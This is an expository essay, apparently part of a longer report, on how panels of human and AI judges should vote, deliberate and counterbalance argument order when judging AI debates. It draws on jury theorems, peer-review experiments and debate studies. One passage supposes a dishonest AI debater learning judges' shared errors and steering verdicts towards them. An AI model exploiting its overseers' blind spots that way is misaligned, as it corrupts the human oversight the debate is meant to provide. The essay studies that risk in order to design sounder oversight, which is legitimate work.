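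The margin of a vote indicates how likely the verdict is to be right. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate that 14 independent advisers with p = 0.7 are right 93.8% of the time, but only 84.5% of the time when they split 8 to 6. Under their assumptions only the margin matters, so an 8 to 6 split is as reliable as two advisers who agree. Some disagreement is expected even on a reliable panel. Among 20 advisers who are each right 90% of the time, at least two dissent about 61% of the time, yet the majority is almost never wrong. A debate could send narrow verdicts to more judges. However, a narrow split may also mean that p is closer to one half on that question than on most, in which case the verdict is less reliable than the formula suggests.

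### Judges who make the same mistakes

Judges who never speak to one another can still make the same mistakes. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) imagine a government in late 2007 that asks a group of economists whether a recession is coming and stops them from conferring. The economists all read the same misleading figures about banks' balance sheets and rely on the same theories. The same weather might even give them all headaches.

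If every pair of judges has the same error correlation ρ (not to be confused with an argument's sensitivity), the average of n votes varies as much as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent votes. This number is the effective panel size. With ρ = 0.2, seven judges are worth 3.2 independent ones and 100 judges are worth 4.8. However many judges vote, the effective size never exceeds 1/ρ, which here is 5.

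Krishna Ladha extended Condorcet's theorem to correlated votes in 1992. As Arrhenius and Markström state the result, a majority is right with probability at least d²/(σ² + d²), where d is the expected number of correct votes beyond half and σ² is the variance of the number of correct votes. If all judges share the same p and ρ, this simplifies to

(p − ½)² / ((p − ½)² + p(1 − p)/m),

where m is the effective panel size, so adding judges improves the guarantee only as far as it raises m. The guarantee is weak. For seven independent judges with p = 0.7 it promises 57%, although the true figure is 87%. It ensures that a very large panel beats a single judge only if ρ is below (p − ½)²/p², or about 0.08 when p = 0.7. Above that, a panel may still do better, and according to *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026), Ladha showed in 1993 that it often does, by a margin that shrinks as correlation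 rises. Kaniovski (2008) found that enlarging a positively correlated jury can even make it worse, up to a certain size.

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) uses a beta-binomial model for a closer estimate. In this model, the probability that a judge is right varies between questions around an average of p, and it varies more when ρ is higher. With p = 0.7 and ρ = 0.2, a majority vote of seven judges is right 78% of the time, the same as for three independent judges. Seven independent judges would be right 87% of the time.

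For an oracle, the source of the correlation also matters. The misleading bank figures would mislead a second panel of economists too, so a cause like this, which recurs whenever the question is asked, lowers accuracy but not repeatability. Causes specific to one sitting, such as the weather, lower both, because a second panel might meet on a day with better weather and reach a different answer.

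Suppose that each judge is right with probability 0.9 on 80% of questions and with probability 0.2 on the other 20%. Across all questions, ρ is 0.43, so seven judges have an effective size of only 2. Their majority vote is right 80% of the time, barely more than the 76% of a single judge, and no panel of any size can do better. But their repeatability is 0.98, because a second panel usually gets the same hard questions wrong.

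Now suppose that a single question has p = 0.7 on average, but on half of all days every judge is alert and has a 0.9 probability of being right, and on the other half every judge is tired and has a 0.5 probability. The correlation between votes in the same sitting is only 0.19. Yet two panels of seven that meet on different days agree just 62% of the time, compared with 78% if votes were independent, and larger panels would add almost nothing. Judges who vote at different times and places would avoid this problem, but a shared rubric or a discussion might also make votes correlated.

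Dietrich and Spiekermann prove a jury theorem for the first kind of correlation. They assume that votes are independent once the question and its circumstances are fixed, and that easy questions are at least as common as hard ones, in that a judge's chance p of being right is ½ + x at least as often as it is ½ − x, for every x. Larger panels are then more accurate, but their accuracy approaches the share of questions that most judges get right rather than 100%. Without the second assumption, a panel can be less accurate than a single judge. If half of all questions have p = 0.99 and the other half p = 0.49, a single judge is right 74% of the time and an enormous panel only 50%. This decline is mostly theoretical, since seven judges would still be right 74% of the time and the drop only becomes serious with thousands of judges. But on a question with p = 0.2, even a small panel is much less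 likely to be right than a single judge.

### Two committees for the same papers

Measuring repeatability directly requires two panels that judge the same cases without knowing of each other. The machine learning conference NeurIPS has done this twice, and both times the panels were much less repeatable than an oracle. In 2021 its organisers sent about a tenth of submissions to two separate committees, each with its own area chair and reviewers, normally three or more. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees reached opposite decisions on 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0%, which gives a repeatability of 0.77. Committees that accepted papers at random at the same rate would have agreed 65% of the time, so Cohen's kappa was about 0.34. One committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

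These figures count 118 papers as agreements because their authors withdrew them after seeing the first reviews. Without those papers, the committees disagreed on 26.6% of papers, and kappa falls to about 0.31. Missing author replies may have increased disagreement, but probably only slightly. For 50 papers, the authors replied only to the committee that had given the higher scores, so the other committee decided without a reply. A paper was normally accepted if either committee wanted it, and only two of these 50 were accepted, so they can explain few of the 203 split decisions.

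Agreement within one committee was a poor predictor of the other's decision. For 24 papers, both committees were unanimous but reached opposite decisions. When the organisers showed area chairs the other committee's reviews, the chairs called the paper borderline in 48% of responses, stood by the original decision in 45%, and said the other committee had been right in 7%. In some cases, one committee had found an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work that the other had missed. Voting does little to catch such a flaw if only one reviewer on the panel notices it.

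The first experiment, in 2014, had similar results, with opposite decisions on 43 of 166 papers. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) splits each reviewer's score into the paper's quality (variance 1.28), the reviewer's general leniency (0.24) and a personal opinion about that paper (1.27). After correction for leniency, half of the remaining variation was personal opinion.

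On this model, the average scores of two committees with three independent reviewers each should have a correlation of 1.28/(1.28 + 1.27/3), or 0.75. The measured correlation was 0.55, with a standard error of 0.065. Cortes and Lawrence treat it as a good match for the model's figure of 0.50, but that figure applies to individual reviewers. The shortfall from 0.75 suggests that some of the agreement among reviewers was specific to their committee, perhaps because they had read one another's reviews. That kind of agreement would lower repeatability.

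The committees discussed papers before deciding, so neither experiment tests separate voting. The committees also judged originality and importance, which are partly matters of taste. A well-run debate should end on a much narrower question, such as whether a paragraph contains a particular claim, and panels may agree far more often on that.

Cortes and Lawrence warn against treating consistency as a goal in itself, since two committees that accepted papers by the length of their reference lists would agree perfectly. They argue that because reviewers will make some errors, it may be better if those errors vary, so that no type of paper always loses. Consistent errors are a further concern in debate, because a dishonest debater can learn them and steer the judge towards them.

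### How correlated are the errors?

The NeurIPS papers have no known right answers, so they can't show how often reviewers were wrong together, but AI judges have been tested on questions that do have known answers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine AI models from seven model families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On the main set of 1,000 items, their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. Nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

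People did better in the same study, where ten human labels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, depending on the dataset. This implies a ρ of roughly 0.08 to 0.16. But Kohli defined the correct answer as the majority view of 100 human annotators, so the study missed any mistake that most people make, which is the kind a panel fails to remove. The true correlation between human judges could be much higher, particularly on questions where a skilled debater is trying to mislead them.

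### Giving some votes more weight

A panel can give more weight to the votes of its better judges. If judges err independently, the best weight for a judge who is right with probability p is log(p/(1 − p)). With these weights, one judge who is right 90% of the time outvotes five who are each right 60% of the time, because the one judge's odds of being right are 9 to 1 and the five judges' combined odds are about 7.6 to 1.

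Setting these weights requires an estimate of each judge's skill. The simplest way to get one is to test judges on questions with known answers. In 1979 the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a method that doesn't need known answers. It starts by treating the majority verdict on each question as provisionally correct. It then estimates how often each judge gives each answer when the truth is yes and when it is no. It uses these estimates to reweight the votes, updates the provisional answers, and repeats the process until nothing changes. This can correct for a judge who says yes too readily or one who guesses.

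The method fails when judges share errors. If most of them are wrong about the same questions, it treats their answer as correct and gives less weight to the dissenters who were right. With the nine AI judges, Dawid and Skene's method reduced accuracy from 72.0% to 70.7% on the main dataset, and its largest gain on any dataset was less than one percentage point. Even weights based on the correct answers raised accuracy only to 72.2%. Human panels with less correlated errors and larger differences in skill would probably gain more. Weighting also makes verdicts less repeatable, because they depend more heavily on a few people, whose judgment varies from day to day.

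Confidence is easier to collect than a record of past accuracy, because judges can state it with each vote. But the psychologist Asher Koriat argues that people's confidence follows how popular an answer is rather than whether it is true. In *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?* (2012), he paired people who had answered separately and took the more confident person's answer. This beat the better member of the pair on questions that most people got right, but did worse than individuals on questions that most people got wrong. If so, weighting votes by confidence would do much the same as adding more judges, and would fail on the same questions.

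The NeurIPS data fit part of this objection. Cortes and Lawrence found that reviewers' stated confidence correlated at 0.39 between the two committees, although the form asked only how sure each reviewer was. So confidence depends partly on the paper, and they suspect that clear writing makes everyone more confident. Among accepted papers, however, confidence predicted later citations better than the quality scores did, so it was still informative. Debaters control how clearly they write, which makes judges' confidence risky to reward.

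### Asking the same judge again

A cheaper alternative is to ask one person several times. In *Measuring the Crowd Within* (2008), Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people to estimate facts such as the share of the world's airports that are in the United States, then to guess again either immediately or three weeks later. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess. An immediate second guess improved accuracy about a tenth as much as a guess from another person, and one made three weeks later about a third as much.

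Asking the same person repeatedly averages out their occasion noise but not their general leniency or particular blind spots, so enough repetition produces a fixed oracle that gives one person's usual views. The Texas magistrates were far more consistent with themselves than with one another, which suggests that most of the inconsistency is between people and that asking the same person again would not reduce it.

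AI judges gain even less from repetition. When Yang and colleagues sampled the same model several times, the correlation between its errors ranged from 0.66 to 0.97. One small model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

### The cost of panels in a debate

The number of judgments a panel makes in a debate is the number of questions times the number of judges per question. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) puts a limit on the number of questions. It defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits that a judge must read, from the transcript or the original input, to decide a debate correctly. If a logic circuit with s gates can compute the answer, log₂ s + 3 bits are enough. The debate works like the three-move protocol, with gates as the steps. The judge reads log₂ s bits to find out which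 gate the challenger disputes and three more to check it, one for its claimed output and two for its inputs.

They also prove that for every problem that debate can decide efficiently, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. For an input of a million bits, the judge reads about 20. Letting the judge choose at random what to read would reduce that number very little.

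The judge in this model reads every bit without error, and the paper leaves open how questions about human values would change the count. Suppose each of the 20 bits were a human judgement with p = 0.7, and all 20 had to be right. For the debate to be 95% reliable, each bit would need 45 independent judges, or 900 judgements in all. But most of the bits only locate the disputed step, and a computer can read those. If the dispute comes down to one human judgement, about 15 judges are enough at p = 0.7, and about 270 at p = 0.55. The number of judgements needed therefore depends much more on the difficulty of the hardest question than on the length of the debate.

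Panels help most when a procedure relies on many debates. In the protocol from Li and colleagues, an honest defender may have to win 293 debates in a row. With a single judge per debate who errs 1% of the time, the defender wins them all only 5% of the time. Three independent judges per debate raise that to 92%, but this requires 879 judgements. If each judge errs 5% of the time, it takes seven per debate, or 2,051 judgements, to reach 94%. Correlated errors remove most of the improvement. With three judges who each err 1% of the time and whose errors are correlated at ρ = 0.2, the honest defender wins all 293 debates only about 24% of the time.

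## Should judges discuss a case before they decide?

The formulas for voting panels assume that judges never talk to one another. Most real panels do talk, and this can make them more accurate. Suppose the right verdict in a debate depends on a hidden flaw, and each of three judges has a 40% chance of noticing it and otherwise gets the verdict wrong. Two or more judges notice it only 35% of the time, so a majority vote usually fails. But at least one judge notices it 78% of the time. If that judge can show the flaw to the others, discussion more than doubles the panel's accuracy. The verdict also becomes more repeatable, with two such panels agreeing 66% of the time instead of 54%.

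Discussion can also make a panel worse. Suppose each of three judges has an 80% chance of being right, but none can prove to the others that they are right. If they vote separately, the majority is right 90% of the time. If they all go along with the first speaker instead, the panel looks more reliable because it is always unanimous, but it is right only 80% of the time, and agreement between two such panels falls from 81% to 68%.

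### What judges gain by talking

In *Optimally interacting minds* (Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues, 2010), pairs of people saw two brief displays and had to say which one contained a faint target. Each person answered alone, and when the two disagreed, they talked until they agreed on a joint answer. Pairs of similar ability did better than their better member. The benefit disappeared when the two could exchange only their choices, which suggests that they had been comparing how sure they felt. The benefit remained when nobody told them which answers were right, which matters here because the judge of a debate usually never finds out.

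The results fit a formula. If s₁ and s₂ measure how well each person detects the target, the pair's joint sensitivity is (s₁ + s₂)/√2. Two people with a sensitivity of 1 reach 1.41 together. If the second person's sensitivity is only 0.2, the pair reaches 0.85, which is worse than the first person would do alone. The pair does as well as its stronger member when the weaker one is about 41% as sensitive. Below that, the weaker member's confidence makes the joint decision worse, because the pair gives it the same weight as the stronger member's. A panel that mixes statisticians with people who can't follow the statistics could have the same problem.

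In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds*, Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) studied larger groups. They asked 5,180 people at an event in Buenos Aires to estimate quantities such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. Everyone first answered eight questions alone. Groups of five then discussed four of the questions, with one minute per question to agree on an answer, and finally everyone answered alone again. The average of four group answers had about half the error of the average of 1,400 initial answers. A second attempt at the questions that people had not discussed reduced the error by less than 3%, so thinking twice does not explain the improvement.

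A single group, however, did no better than the average of its five members' initial answers. The advantage appeared only when Navajas and colleagues combined three or more groups. Discussion reduced bias and brought the members of each group closer together, but group averages varied more after discussion than before. Averaging several groups removes much of this noise and keeps the lower bias. A single panel that discusses a case gets the noise too, so it would probably be less repeatable than a panel that votes without discussion.

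Some of the benefit may not carry over to debates. Part of it may come from discarding one member's wild guess, which a group can do when it estimates a number but not when it chooses between two answers. Discarding wild guesses can't explain all of the benefit, though, because the groups also beat simple rules that discount extreme answers, such as taking the median. In a follow-up experiment, 100 students rated "We shared arguments and reasoned together" as the best description of how they had reached agreement.

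### What they lose

People can also influence one another without exchanging reasons. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) put 144 students in Zurich in separate cubicles, 12 to a session, and asked them to estimate quantities such as the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006. Each student answered every question five times, and on some questions they saw the group's average or everyone's answers between rounds. They earned money only for accuracy, so they had no incentive to conform. Their answers converged anyway, but the group did not become significantly more accurate. The students also became more confident, and the true value ended up nearer the edge of the range of answers. Someone consulting such a group could easily mistake its close agreement and high confidence for signs of accuracy.

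Later researchers disputed how general this result is. Gürçay, Mellers and Baron, in *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2015), found the result surprising because earlier work had shown that people become more accurate when they see a summary of others' answers or arguments. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (2022), reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and concluded that the effect depends on how the initial estimates are spread and on whether a few people have most of the influence.

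The evidence so far concerns accuracy. The best evidence on repeatability comes from peer review, where researchers have had separate groups discuss the same submission. *A large scale randomized controlled trial on herding in peer-review discussions* (Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues, 2023) summarises these studies and reports that discussion increases agreement within each group, but does not improve agreement between groups and often reduces it. One of the studies attributes much of the variation between groups to the way reviewers talked about calibrating their scores, so each group may have settled on its own standard. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions under EU's Seventh Framework Programme* similarly reports that, in earlier studies of large grant panels, discussion reduced disagreement between members without making the final score more reliable.

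Stelmakh and colleagues suspected that groups might follow whoever spoke first. They tested this on 1,544 borderline papers at the machine learning conference ICML in 2020. For a random half of the papers, the organisers asked the most favourable reviewer to open the discussion, and for the other half they asked the most critical one. The researchers found no evidence that this choice affected which papers the conference accepted. The reviewers had all written full reviews before the discussion, which may have made them harder to sway.

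### Voting before and after the discussion

In the Delphi method, people also commit to an answer before they learn what others think. Participants answer a private questionnaire, receive a summary of the group's answers or arguments, and then answer again, usually without knowing who said what. The organiser takes the mean or median of the final answers. Anonymity may reduce social pressure, and the extra rounds let people change their minds. The experiment in Zurich had the same structure, but the students saw only numbers, so they couldn't tell whether someone who disagreed with them had a good reason.

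The US National Institutes of Health uses a face-to-face version to review grant applications. *An Analysis of Preliminary and Post-Discussion Priority Scores for Grant Applications* describes how three or more panel members write critiques and give preliminary scores, then the whole panel discusses the application and votes. The discussion usually changes little. *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* cites estimates that it moves 10% to 13% of proposals across the funding line.

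A panel that judges AI debates can vote privately before discussion with almost no extra effort. This preserves the judges' independent verdicts, so designers can check whether discussion improved on them. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists as an open question whether people give AI systems better training signals if they discuss their preferences first.

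### An experiment with judges of AI debates

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) compared several of these procedures in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. In one pair, about American policy in the 1970s, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, and the false one was that it funded exploratory research and then gave up on the idea.

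Two copies of the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the two statements over three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. Carro and colleagues prepared each debate in both argument orders, making 200 debates. Participants recruited online chose a statement and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then read one debate, chose again and gave a new rating. About half had started with a mistaken general belief about the topic, for instance that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Carro and colleagues recruited about 690 people and report keeping 507, although the groups in their results add up to 493.

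| Procedure | Verdicts counted | Correct before the debate | Correct after the debate | Correct after discussion | p, debate | p, discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% | – | .028 | – |
| One judge, asked a related question afterwards | 89 people | 50.6% | 58.4% | – | 1.0 | – |
| One judge, with a single AI adviser instead of a debate | 80 people | 51.3% | 48.8% | – | 1.0 | – |
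| Majority vote of three | 72 panels | 43.1% | 62.5% | – | .028 | – |
| Confidence-weighted vote of three | 72 panels | 45.8% | 65.3% | – | .028 | – |
| Discussion between people | 127 people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% | .118 | 1.0 |
| Discussion between one person and two AI systems | 105 people | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Most of the p-values come from McNemar's test, which compares the number of people who switched to the right answer with the number who switched away from it. For the related question, the p-value comes from a test that compares final accuracy with chance. All the p-values are corrected for the number of tests.

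Of the 92 single judges, 19 switched to the right answer after the debate and 4 switched away from it. A single AI adviser that argued for one assigned answer while the judge asked questions did not improve accuracy but raised average confidence from 57 to 73.

The single judges were still not very reliable after the debate. Their accuracy was 57.6%, and with 92 people the 95% confidence interval is roughly 47% to 67%, which includes chance. They also began 10 percentage points below the people who had a single adviser, so they had more room to improve. The debates clearly corrected more people than they misled, but the evidence that debates work better than a single adviser is weaker than it looks from the two p-values.

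### Votes compared with discussion

Carro and colleagues formed 72 voting panels of three after the fact by grouping people from the single-judge and discussion experiments who had read the same debate. They used the verdicts those people gave before any discussion. In the weighted version, each vote counts in proportion to the judge's confidence, so one judge with a confidence of 90 outvotes two with 40 each.

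Weighted voting had the highest final accuracy of any procedure with human judges, but it beat plain voting by only two panels, a difference that could easily be chance. After the debate, 47 of the 72 panels were right with weighted votes and 45 with plain votes. Before the debate, the numbers were 33 and 31, so both methods gained 14 panels.

The gain of 19 percentage points also overstates what voting contributes. Individually, the same 216 people gained only 13 points. A majority vote magnifies a group's leaning, so a panel's accuracy can start below its members' and end above it. Across the three experiments that supplied the voters, 58.6% of people were right after the debate. Three independent judges with that accuracy would reach the right majority about 63% of the time, almost exactly as often as the panels did.

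Voting did not overcome misconceptions that most members of a panel shared. A plain vote reached the right verdict 83.3% of the time when most members had started with the correct general belief, but only 41.7% of the time when most had started with the mistaken one. Weighting the votes raised the lower figure only to 44.4%.

In the discussion experiment, two to four people who had read the same debate talked in an online chat room for 3 to 10 minutes. A coordinator encouraged everyone to take part, and each person then gave a final verdict privately. Discussion barely changed accuracy. Six people switched to the right answer and seven switched away from it. In total, about one in ten changed their mind, much as in grant review. Average confidence still rose from 65.8 to 71.1.

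Voting and discussion ended at almost the same accuracy, 62.5% for the voting panels and 62.2% for the people who discussed the case, though the first figure counts panels and the second counts individuals. Voting shows the larger gain mainly because its panels started lower, so these results don't show that voting is more accurate than discussion. The experiment does suggest that a few minutes of talk add little when everyone has read the same short transcript and nobody knows the subject. These judges had very little evidence to share. Experts who had each checked a different source might have gained much more from talking.

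In the mixed discussions, each person talked with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, which argued for opposite statements. Carro and colleagues did not tell participants what they were talking to. Nine people switched to the right answer and six switched away from it, while average confidence rose from 71 to 76. Because the AI systems had assigned sides, the discussion was closer to a second debate than to a panel of three judges deliberating.

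### Confidence as a filter

Confidence may be more useful for deciding which verdicts to accept than for weighting votes. Carro and colleagues pooled the verdicts that people gave after the debate but before any discussion in the single-judge and human discussion experiments. Of these verdicts, 61.3% were correct. The share was 74.0% among verdicts with a confidence of at least 75, and 75.0% among those with a confidence of at least 85.

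Only about 60 verdicts (27.6%) met the highest threshold, so their 75% accuracy could be off by about 10 points either way. The people who gave them were also overconfident, since they had claimed to be at least 85% sure. A debate system could still accept confident verdicts and send the rest to more judges. It should record confidence before any discussion, because discussion in this experiment made people more confident but not more accurate.

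### Conformity and diversity in panels of AI judges

Carro and colleagues also tested panels of AI judges instructed to hold either a correct or a mistaken belief about the topic. These panels showed much clearer signs of conformity. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority changed their answer during discussion 25.1% of the time, and judges in the majority 8.2%. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the figures were 53.8% and 5.1%, and accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% (p = .022).

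Discussion improved accuracy only when the AI judges differed. In panels of seven that mixed several models and gave each judge a different persona, accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3% during discussion (p = .006). In panels of seven identical models, it went from 50.9% to 48.1% (p = .13). Because the models and personas varied together, it is unclear which mattered. The experiment also did not vary the diversity of human panels, so the case for choosing human judges with different backgrounds rests on the argument about correlated errors.

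Increasing the panel from three judges to seven made no significant difference under any procedure, but the design made a large improvement unlikely. Whatever the panel's size, the instructions gave most members the correct belief in half of the panels and the mistaken belief in the other half. Adding members in the same proportions could do little to correct a majority that started out wrong.

### How to measure repeatability

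Carro and colleagues measured accuracy, which is a poor guide to repeatability. If voting panels are right in 62.5% of debates, two panels could agree on anywhere from 53% to 100% of verdicts. They would agree on 53% if every debate had the same 62.5% chance of a correct verdict, and on all of them, like a deterministic oracle, if every panel got the same debates right.

A repeat-judging arm, modelled on the duplicate committees at NeurIPS, would settle the matter. Two panels drawn at random from the same pool would judge each debate separately. Members would vote privately, discuss the case with their panel, and vote privately again. Experimenters would then compare how often the two panels' majorities matched before and after discussion. If the peer review studies are a guide, discussion would increase agreement within each panel but not between the two panels.

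With 100 debates and panels of three, this would take 600 people, not many more than Carro and colleagues kept. If about 60% of the paired verdicts matched, the standard error would be about 5 percentage points, enough to detect a large effect of discussion but not a small one. Some judges could judge the same debate again a few weeks later, which would separate differences between people from changes within one person. Part of the work needs no new participants, because the public data include debates that at least three people judged. Anyone could use them to calculate how often two individuals reached the same verdict.

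### Choosing a procedure

Indirect evidence from peer review and estimation tasks suggests that separate private votes are more repeatable than discussion. In the one experiment that tried both on AI debates, separate votes were about as accurate as discussion. They also take less of the judges' time and keep the errors of different judges closer to independent, which the proofs require when they combine many verdicts. Weighting the votes by confidence is easy, but nobody has shown that it helps human judges of debates.

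Discussion is worthwhile when one judge may have found something the others can check, such as a misquoted source or a calculation error. Judges should vote and state their confidence before they talk, then vote privately again afterward. Designers should also use several small groups instead of one large one. With 15 judges, for example, five groups of three could discuss the case separately, and the majority of the five group verdicts would decide it. Anyone calculating the panel's reliability should then count five votes rather than 15.

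## What does changing the order of the arguments correct?

If all 15 judges on a panel read the same side of a debate first, any advantage of speaking first or last pushes every vote the same way, and neither voting nor discussion removes it. A primacy effect occurs when earlier material counts for more, and a recency effect when later material does. Qiao and Lagnado (2025) point out in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step* that British rules let the defendant address the court last, while in American federal trials the prosecution gets a final rebuttal.

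### Why order affects people

The best-known explanation is the belief-adjustment model, which Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published in 1992. A person holds a belief between 0 and 1 and adjusts it as each piece of evidence arrives:

S_k = S_{k−1} + w_k (s(x_k) − R)

S_{k−1} is the belief before the kth piece of evidence and S_k the belief after it. s(x_k) is how strongly the person thinks this piece supports or undermines the claim, from −1 to +1. R is a reference point, which is zero when the person asks only whether the evidence is for or against the claim. The weight w_k is αS_{k−1} for evidence against the claim and β(1 − S_{k−1}) for evidence in favour, where α and β measure the person's sensitivity to each kind. Evidence against the claim therefore lowers a strong belief more than a weak one, while evidence in favour raises a weak belief more.

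Suppose a judge starts at 0.5, α and β are both 1, and each side has one argument of strength 0.6. If the argument in favour comes first, the belief rises to 0.8 and then falls to 0.32. If it comes second, the belief falls to 0.2 and then rises to 0.68. In both cases the judge ends up favouring the side that spoke last, and the two final beliefs differ by 0.36. This difference is the product of the two strengths, whatever the judge believed at the start, so order should matter most when both sides have a strong case.

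*Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports experiments that support this. People showed recency effects when the evidence was mixed, and the effects were larger when the pieces of evidence differed more in strength. The effects persisted even after training meant to help people understand the task. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) notes that the model predicts no order effect when all the evidence points the same way.

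The order of the arguments affects the judge less in a debate than in a trial, because the speakers take turns. If each side has three arguments of strength 0.3 and the judge hears one whole case before the other, the model gives a final belief of 0.28 or 0.72, depending on which side goes first. If the sides alternate, it gives 0.42 or 0.58.

The model's predictions also depend on when the judge has to answer. A judge who updates an opinion after every piece of evidence should show recency. In a short, simple task with a single answer at the end, the judge should show primacy, because the first item serves as an anchor and the judge adjusts it only once for all the rest. In complex tasks, Hogarth and Einhorn expected judges to update step by step even when they answer only at the end, and so to show recency.

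Other theories differ in the details. According to Bond, Carlson and colleagues (2006), Hastie and Park argue nearly the reverse, that primacy occurs in opinions people form as they go and recency in opinions they reconstruct from memory. *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating and real-world beliefs* gives a simpler explanation for recency. If people give too little weight to what they already believed, each new piece of evidence dilutes all the earlier ones.

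### How large the effects are

Qiao and Lagnado gave 159 people a summary of a criminal case, with four pieces of evidence for each side. When people rated the probability of guilt after every piece, their average was 67% if the prosecution's evidence came last and 48% if the defence's did, and their verdicts shifted too. When people rated guilt only after reading all of each side's evidence, order made no significant difference, which contradicts Hogarth and Einhorn's prediction for complex tasks. But with about 40 people per order, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of several points.

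Legal training doesn't seem to protect people from order effects. In *Order Effects and the Evaluation Bias in Legal Decision Making*, Wojciechowski, White and colleagues (2025) gave summaries of six real Polish cases to 40 judges, 18 prosecutors, 22 defence attorneys and 40 people without legal training, who rated guilt from 1 to 10. Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) report in *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* that the average rating was 5.38 when the incriminating evidence came last and 4.54 when it came first. When people also rated guilt halfway through, the averages were 5.77 and 4.00, so the extra question roughly doubled the effect.

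Wojciechowski and colleagues found no significant difference between the professions, though the groups were small. Participants read the cases at home, so nobody could check that they followed the intended order. A follow-up study in a laboratory produced the same two effects.

Other results are weaker. In one experiment that Wojciechowski and colleagues review, moving a strong prosecution case from first to last raised the estimated probability of guilt only from 72% to 75%. Another study found no order effect in a medical diagnosis task where family doctors had earlier shown one. Several older studies of mock jurors found primacy. Designers therefore can't correct for order by giving one speaker a fixed handicap, because they wouldn't know how large it should be or which speaker should get it.

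A judge should not have to give a verdict or a confidence rating after hearing only one side, which can make order effects worse. Ratings before and after the debate are probably safer, because neither comes between the two cases.

### The second speaker in AI debates

In a sequential debate, the second speaker has the advantage of replying to what the opponent has just written and of making the final statement, which nobody can answer. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tested how much this matters. Four AI models debated 145 moral and other subjective questions, with three turns each, and another AI model judged the debates.

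Each pair of models had 290 sequential debates. If position made no difference, the second speaker would win between about 128 and 162 of them in 95% of such experiments. The second speaker won more than that in five of the six pairings, all except GPT-o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash. The questions had no agreed answers, so the experiment can't show whether the bias made verdicts less accurate. Human judges might also react differently.

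The judge's recency bias is only one possible cause of the second speaker's advantage. The second speaker may also write better arguments after seeing the opponent's. Reordering the transcript would not correct for this, and it would make the transcript incoherent because replies would appear before the statements they answer.

### Random order and both orders

Suppose a judge is right 70% of the time when the correct side speaks first and 50% when it speaks second. (The arithmetic is the same if the second speaker has the advantage.) If the side arguing for "yes" always spoke first, the judge would be 70% accurate on questions whose answer is yes and 50% accurate on the rest. A dishonest debater would benefit whenever the rule put it first.

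The simplest remedy is to decide by coin toss before each judgement which side speaks first. Accuracy is then 60% on every question, and neither answer has an advantage on average. But individual verdicts are no more consistent. Two judgements of the same question, each with its own coin toss, agree 52% of the time, compared with an average of 54% when the order is fixed (58% if the correct side speaks first and 50% if it speaks second).

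Counterbalancing means having the same case judged in both orders. One judge reads one side first, and a second judge reads the other side first. If they disagree, a third judge reads the case in a random order and decides. The first two judges should be different people, because one person would remember the first reading. In the example, the first two judges are both right 35% of the time, both wrong 15% of the time, and disagree on the remaining 50% of cases. The third judge is right on 60% of those, so overall accuracy is 65%.

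| Procedure | Correct verdicts | Repeatability | Judges needed on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct side always first | 70% | 0.580 | 1 |
| Correct side always second | 50% | 0.500 | 1 |
| Random order | 60% | 0.520 | 1 |
| Both orders, with a third judge if the two disagree | 65.0% | 0.545 | 2.5 |
| Random order for each judge, with a third judge if the two disagree | 64.8% | 0.544 | 2.5 |

The last two rows are almost identical. Nearly all of the improvement comes from having more judges, and very little from making sure they read the case in opposite orders. Disagreement is also weak evidence of an order effect in this example, because two judges who read the case in opposite orders disagree 50% of the time, while two who read it in the same order disagree 46% of the time.

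These figures assume that each verdict is an independent draw. The same accuracies could also arise if every judge reacted alike, and was right in both orders on 50% of debates, wrong in both on 30%, and right on the other 20% only when the correct side spoke first. Judging both orders would then pick out exactly the 20% of debates where order decides the verdict. A third judge of the same kind would not help, because the verdict on these debates would still depend on the random order, and accuracy would stay at 60%. But if an expert who is right on 80% of these debates settled them instead, accuracy would rise to 66%. In this case, counterbalancing is worth the extra judging because it shows which debates need a better judge.

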